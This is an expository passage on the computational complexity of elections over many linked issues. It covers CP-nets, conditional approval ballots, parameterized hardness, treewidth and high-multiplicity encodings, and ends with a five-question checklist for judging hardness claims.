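The problem is NP-hard in the length of these compact ballots. This has no practical effect at 20 issues but a severe one at 50. The hardness result describes how the running time grows, so it is a good guide for groups that keep adding issues, though a town with a dozen questions can ignore it.

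A longer encoding can also be worth using. Fargier and Mengin discuss knowledge compilation, in which a program converts a description in advance into a form that may be much longer but gives fast answers. Their example is software that helps a customer choose a product and must respond immediately. A table of one voter's preference on every pair of candidates takes about 131 kilobytes for ten issues and about 137 gigabytes for 20. The program still has to build the table, but it does so only once, before anyone is waiting.

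### Holding one number fixed

A proof of hardness usually lets several numbers grow at once. Fixing one of them shows which ones the difficulty needs.

If the number of issues m is fixed, so is the number of candidates, and a program can find winners by trying them all. The main remaining source of difficulty is voters' weights. Bribing weighted voters who have individual prices is NP-complete even with a single yes/no issue.

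If the number of voters n is fixed, completed and uncompleted ballots differ in difficulty. On completed ballots, each voter's approved candidates form at most m blocks, and each block fixes the values of some issues and leaves the rest free. A program can find a k-approval winner by trying every way of choosing one block or none from each ballot and checking whether the fixed values conflict. With three voters and 40 issues, that makes at most 68,921 combinations. A program can also check in polynomial time whether a candidate is a Condorcet winner, by going through the possible places where a rival could first differ from the candidate on each ballot.

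These problems are therefore hard only when there are many voters with different priorities. The method is useful only for small groups, because with ten voters there are already more combinations than candidates.

Fixing the number of voters helps much less with uncompleted CP-nets. Comparing two candidates is NP-complete with one voter, and checking whether a candidate is a majority optimum is Π₂ᵖ-complete with three. Much of the difficulty here is in working out what each ballot implies, so it exists even without disagreement among voters.

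If the in-degree is zero, each voter's preference on an issue does not depend on the other issues, and majority voting on uncompleted nets becomes easy. A voter's net then ranks a candidate p above its exact opposite only if p has the voter's preferred value on every issue, so p is the majority optimum exactly when it is the favourite of more than half of the voters. Checking whether p is majority optimal only requires comparing it with the m candidates that differ from it on one issue. If a majority prefers a rival that differs from p on several issues, the same voters also prefer each of those changes made to p separately.

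Even when no issue depends on another, finding a k-approval winner on completed ballots can be NP-hard, because voters may rank the issues in different orders. Dominance remains easy when each issue has one parent but is NP-hard with two.

| Fixed number | What becomes easy | What can stay hard |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | Finding winners | Manipulation and bribery with weighted voters |
| Voters | k-approval winners and Condorcet checks on completed ballots | Dominance, majority and max voting on uncompleted nets |
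| In-degree 0 | Dominance and majority voting on uncompleted nets | k-approval winners and Condorcet checks on completed ballots |
| In-degree 2 | Nothing in general, but ballots stay short | Dominance |

The difficulty can also depend on how many issues two candidates differ on. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* covers ballots whose preferences hold only with certain probabilities. If no issue has more than one parent, computing the probability that one candidate dominates another takes time exponential only in the number of issues on which they differ. Comparing two similar candidates can therefore be fast even when there are many issues. With slightly more general graphs, the problem is #P-hard.

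### Conditional approval ballots

Barrot and Lang proposed another short ballot in 2016, the conditional approval ballot. For each issue, a voter lists the values they approve, given the values of the parent issues. They may approve several values or none. The conditional minisum rule counts the issues on which each voter disapproves of a candidate's value, adds these counts across voters, and elects the candidate with the lowest total.

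Markakis and Papasotiropoulos (2022), in *On the Complexity of Winner Determination and Strategic Control in Conditional Approval*, note that these ballots resemble CP-nets, but neither format can express everything the other can. For example, the four townspeople who want exactly one facility cannot submit an acyclic CP-net. With conditional approval, they can approve both values for the pool, and approve the court only if there is no pool. If the fifth voter approves both facilities unconditionally, "pool only" and "court only" each have one disagreement, "both" has four and "neither" has six.

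Barrot and Lang proved that finding the winner is NP-hard even if all issues have two values and each voter has a single dependency. Such a voter can represent a clause like "x₁ or x₂". They approve either value of x₁, and they approve either value of x₂ if x₁ is yes but only yes if x₁ is no. The voter has a disagreement exactly when the clause is false, so the winner makes as many clauses true as possible, and finding an assignment that does this is NP-hard.

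Each ballot is easy to read on its own. If the input listed each voter's disagreements with every candidate, a program could find the winner in polynomial time by adding them up, so the hardness comes from the compact encoding. Amanatidis, Lampis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Tractability Landscape of the Conditional Minisum Approval Voting Rule*, attribute the difficulty to the number of possible outcomes, since the rule itself is simple.

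With up to three parents per issue, the problem is hard even for a single voter. Suppose each variable of a formula is an issue on which the voter approves both values, and each clause is an issue on which the voter approves yes if the clause is true and nothing otherwise. Some candidate then satisfies the voter on every issue exactly when the formula is satisfiable. In an acyclic CP-net, the voter always prefers one of the two values, so the forward sweep never has to trade one issue against another. A conditional approval ballot can force such trade-offs because the voter may approve neither value.

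Markakis and Papasotiropoulos show that, for ballots with at most one parent per issue, the difficulty of finding the winner depends on the treewidth of a graph combining all the voters' dependencies. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A program can find the winner in polynomial time if the treewidth stays below a constant. Assuming a standard conjecture, no polynomial-time method works for every election in a family whose treewidth grows without limit.

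Simple ballots can combine into a complicated dependency graph. Suppose 100 issues are arranged in ten rows and ten columns, and one voter's dependencies run along the rows while another's run along the columns. Each voter's graph is a set of separate paths, but their union is a grid with treewidth 10. Restricting each ballot separately therefore does not guarantee an easy election. Similarly, acyclic CP-nets can combine into a graph with cycles, in which case the profile is not O-legal.

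Amanatidis and colleagues ask whether any method can be much faster than trying every candidate. Their proof takes a logical formula, splits its variables into groups, and turns each group into an issue and each clause into a voter. With 60 variables in six groups, each issue has 1,024 values, one for each way of setting its ten variables, and the election has 2^60 candidates, one for each way of setting all 60. A method substantially faster than trying them all would refute the strong exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability with v variables takes nearly 2^v steps in the worst case. With one parent per issue, a weaker conjecture still rules out most of the possible speedup.

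Like CP-nets, these ballots become exponentially long if issues can have many parents. Amanatidis and colleagues consider short ballots necessary for a polynomial-time method but show that they are not sufficient. They propose two further restrictions. Under the first, a voter can make an approval depend on other issues only by requiring a group of yes/no issues to have the same outcome. For example, a voter might approve a park only if the town also builds footpaths around it. A program can then find the winner by solving a minimum-cut problem, which means finding the links with the smallest total weight whose removal separates two points of a network.

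The second restriction applies to elections with a constant number of voters and at most one parent per issue. Each voter picks a small set of issues, and every dependency on their ballot must involve at least one of them. An election office can check both restrictions one ballot at a time, but it cannot check the treewidth of the combined graph that way.

### Counting identical ballots

Listing identical ballots once, with a count, can also make the input exponentially shorter. But Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2016), in *High-Multiplicity Election Problems*, found that problems solvable in polynomial time generally remain so under this encoding, and they found no natural exception.

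For instance, an election chair may be allowed to add up to k unregistered voters to help a candidate p win. The usual method adds voters one at a time, which is too slow if k is a 20-digit number. But a program can add 300,000 voters at once if each gives a rival one point and the rival can gain 300,000 points before overtaking p. Network-flow methods also still work, because they can represent a million identical voters as one link with a capacity of a million.

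These shortcuts work because identical voters are interchangeable, so arithmetic can replace a search. Candidates in a CP-net election all differ, so a program needs some other structure to avoid checking them one by one. The forward sweep avoids this when finding a voter's favourite, and counting in binary avoids it for places in a completed ranking. No such shortcut is known for dominance in general.

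Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra construct an artificial exception, a rule under which a candidate wins if they receive exactly half of all approvals. To make candidate p win by adding candidates, the chair must choose ones whose approvals add up to an exact number. This problem can be solved in polynomial time when the voters are listed one by one, but it is NP-complete when the counts are written in binary.

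Finding winners under the Kemeny rule is already hard when ballots are listed one by one, and it becomes harder when each distinct ballot is given with a count of the voters who cast it. The rule looks for a ranking that disagrees as little as possible with the voters' preferences on pairs, and elects the candidate at the top. With listed ballots, deciding whether a candidate wins is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. A program can find the smallest possible disagreement by binary search, using a logarithmic number of questions to an NP solver. With counts, the disagreement can be exponentially large in the size of the input, and the search needs about one question for each of its binary digits. The problem is then complete for Δ₂ᵖ, which allows polynomially many questions.

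Weights and counts are both numbers attached to a ballot, but they affect difficulty differently. Six identical voters can split three and three, which one voter of weight six cannot do. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra find that when the chair may add voters, the same scoring rules are easy with counts as with listed voters. With weights, the problem is NP-complete for nearly all of them.

If an election listed each distinct CP-net once, with a count of the voters who cast it, finding the plurality winner would still be easy, since it takes one forward sweep per distinct ballot. But Dorn and Krüger's method for bribing weighted voters under Level pricing fills in a table whose width grows with the number of voters. With counts, that table could be exponentially wide in the size of the input, so their proof would no longer show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

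### A test for hardness and easiness claims

Five questions help to interpret a claim that some election problem is hard or easy:

1. **What does the input contain?** "NP-hard for CP-nets" is incomplete without the limit on parents, the format of the conditions, and whether voters also give an order of importance. For bribery, one also needs to know whether voters are listed singly or with counts.
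2. **How long would the simplest method take at the size that matters?** California's 14 propositions have 16,384 joint results, and a computer can try them all whatever the complexity class.
3. **Which numbers have to grow for the proof of hardness to work?** A committee of five need not worry about a proof that uses one voter per clause, but it should worry about one that works with three voters.
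4. **If the problem is easy, which ballots does the format exclude?** If the known hard cases all need excluded ballots, the result may say little about voters who would have liked to cast them.
5. **If the problem is easy, is it still the original problem?** A completed ranking may include preferences that the voter never stated, and a sequential vote compares the winner with only m of its 2^m − 1 rivals.
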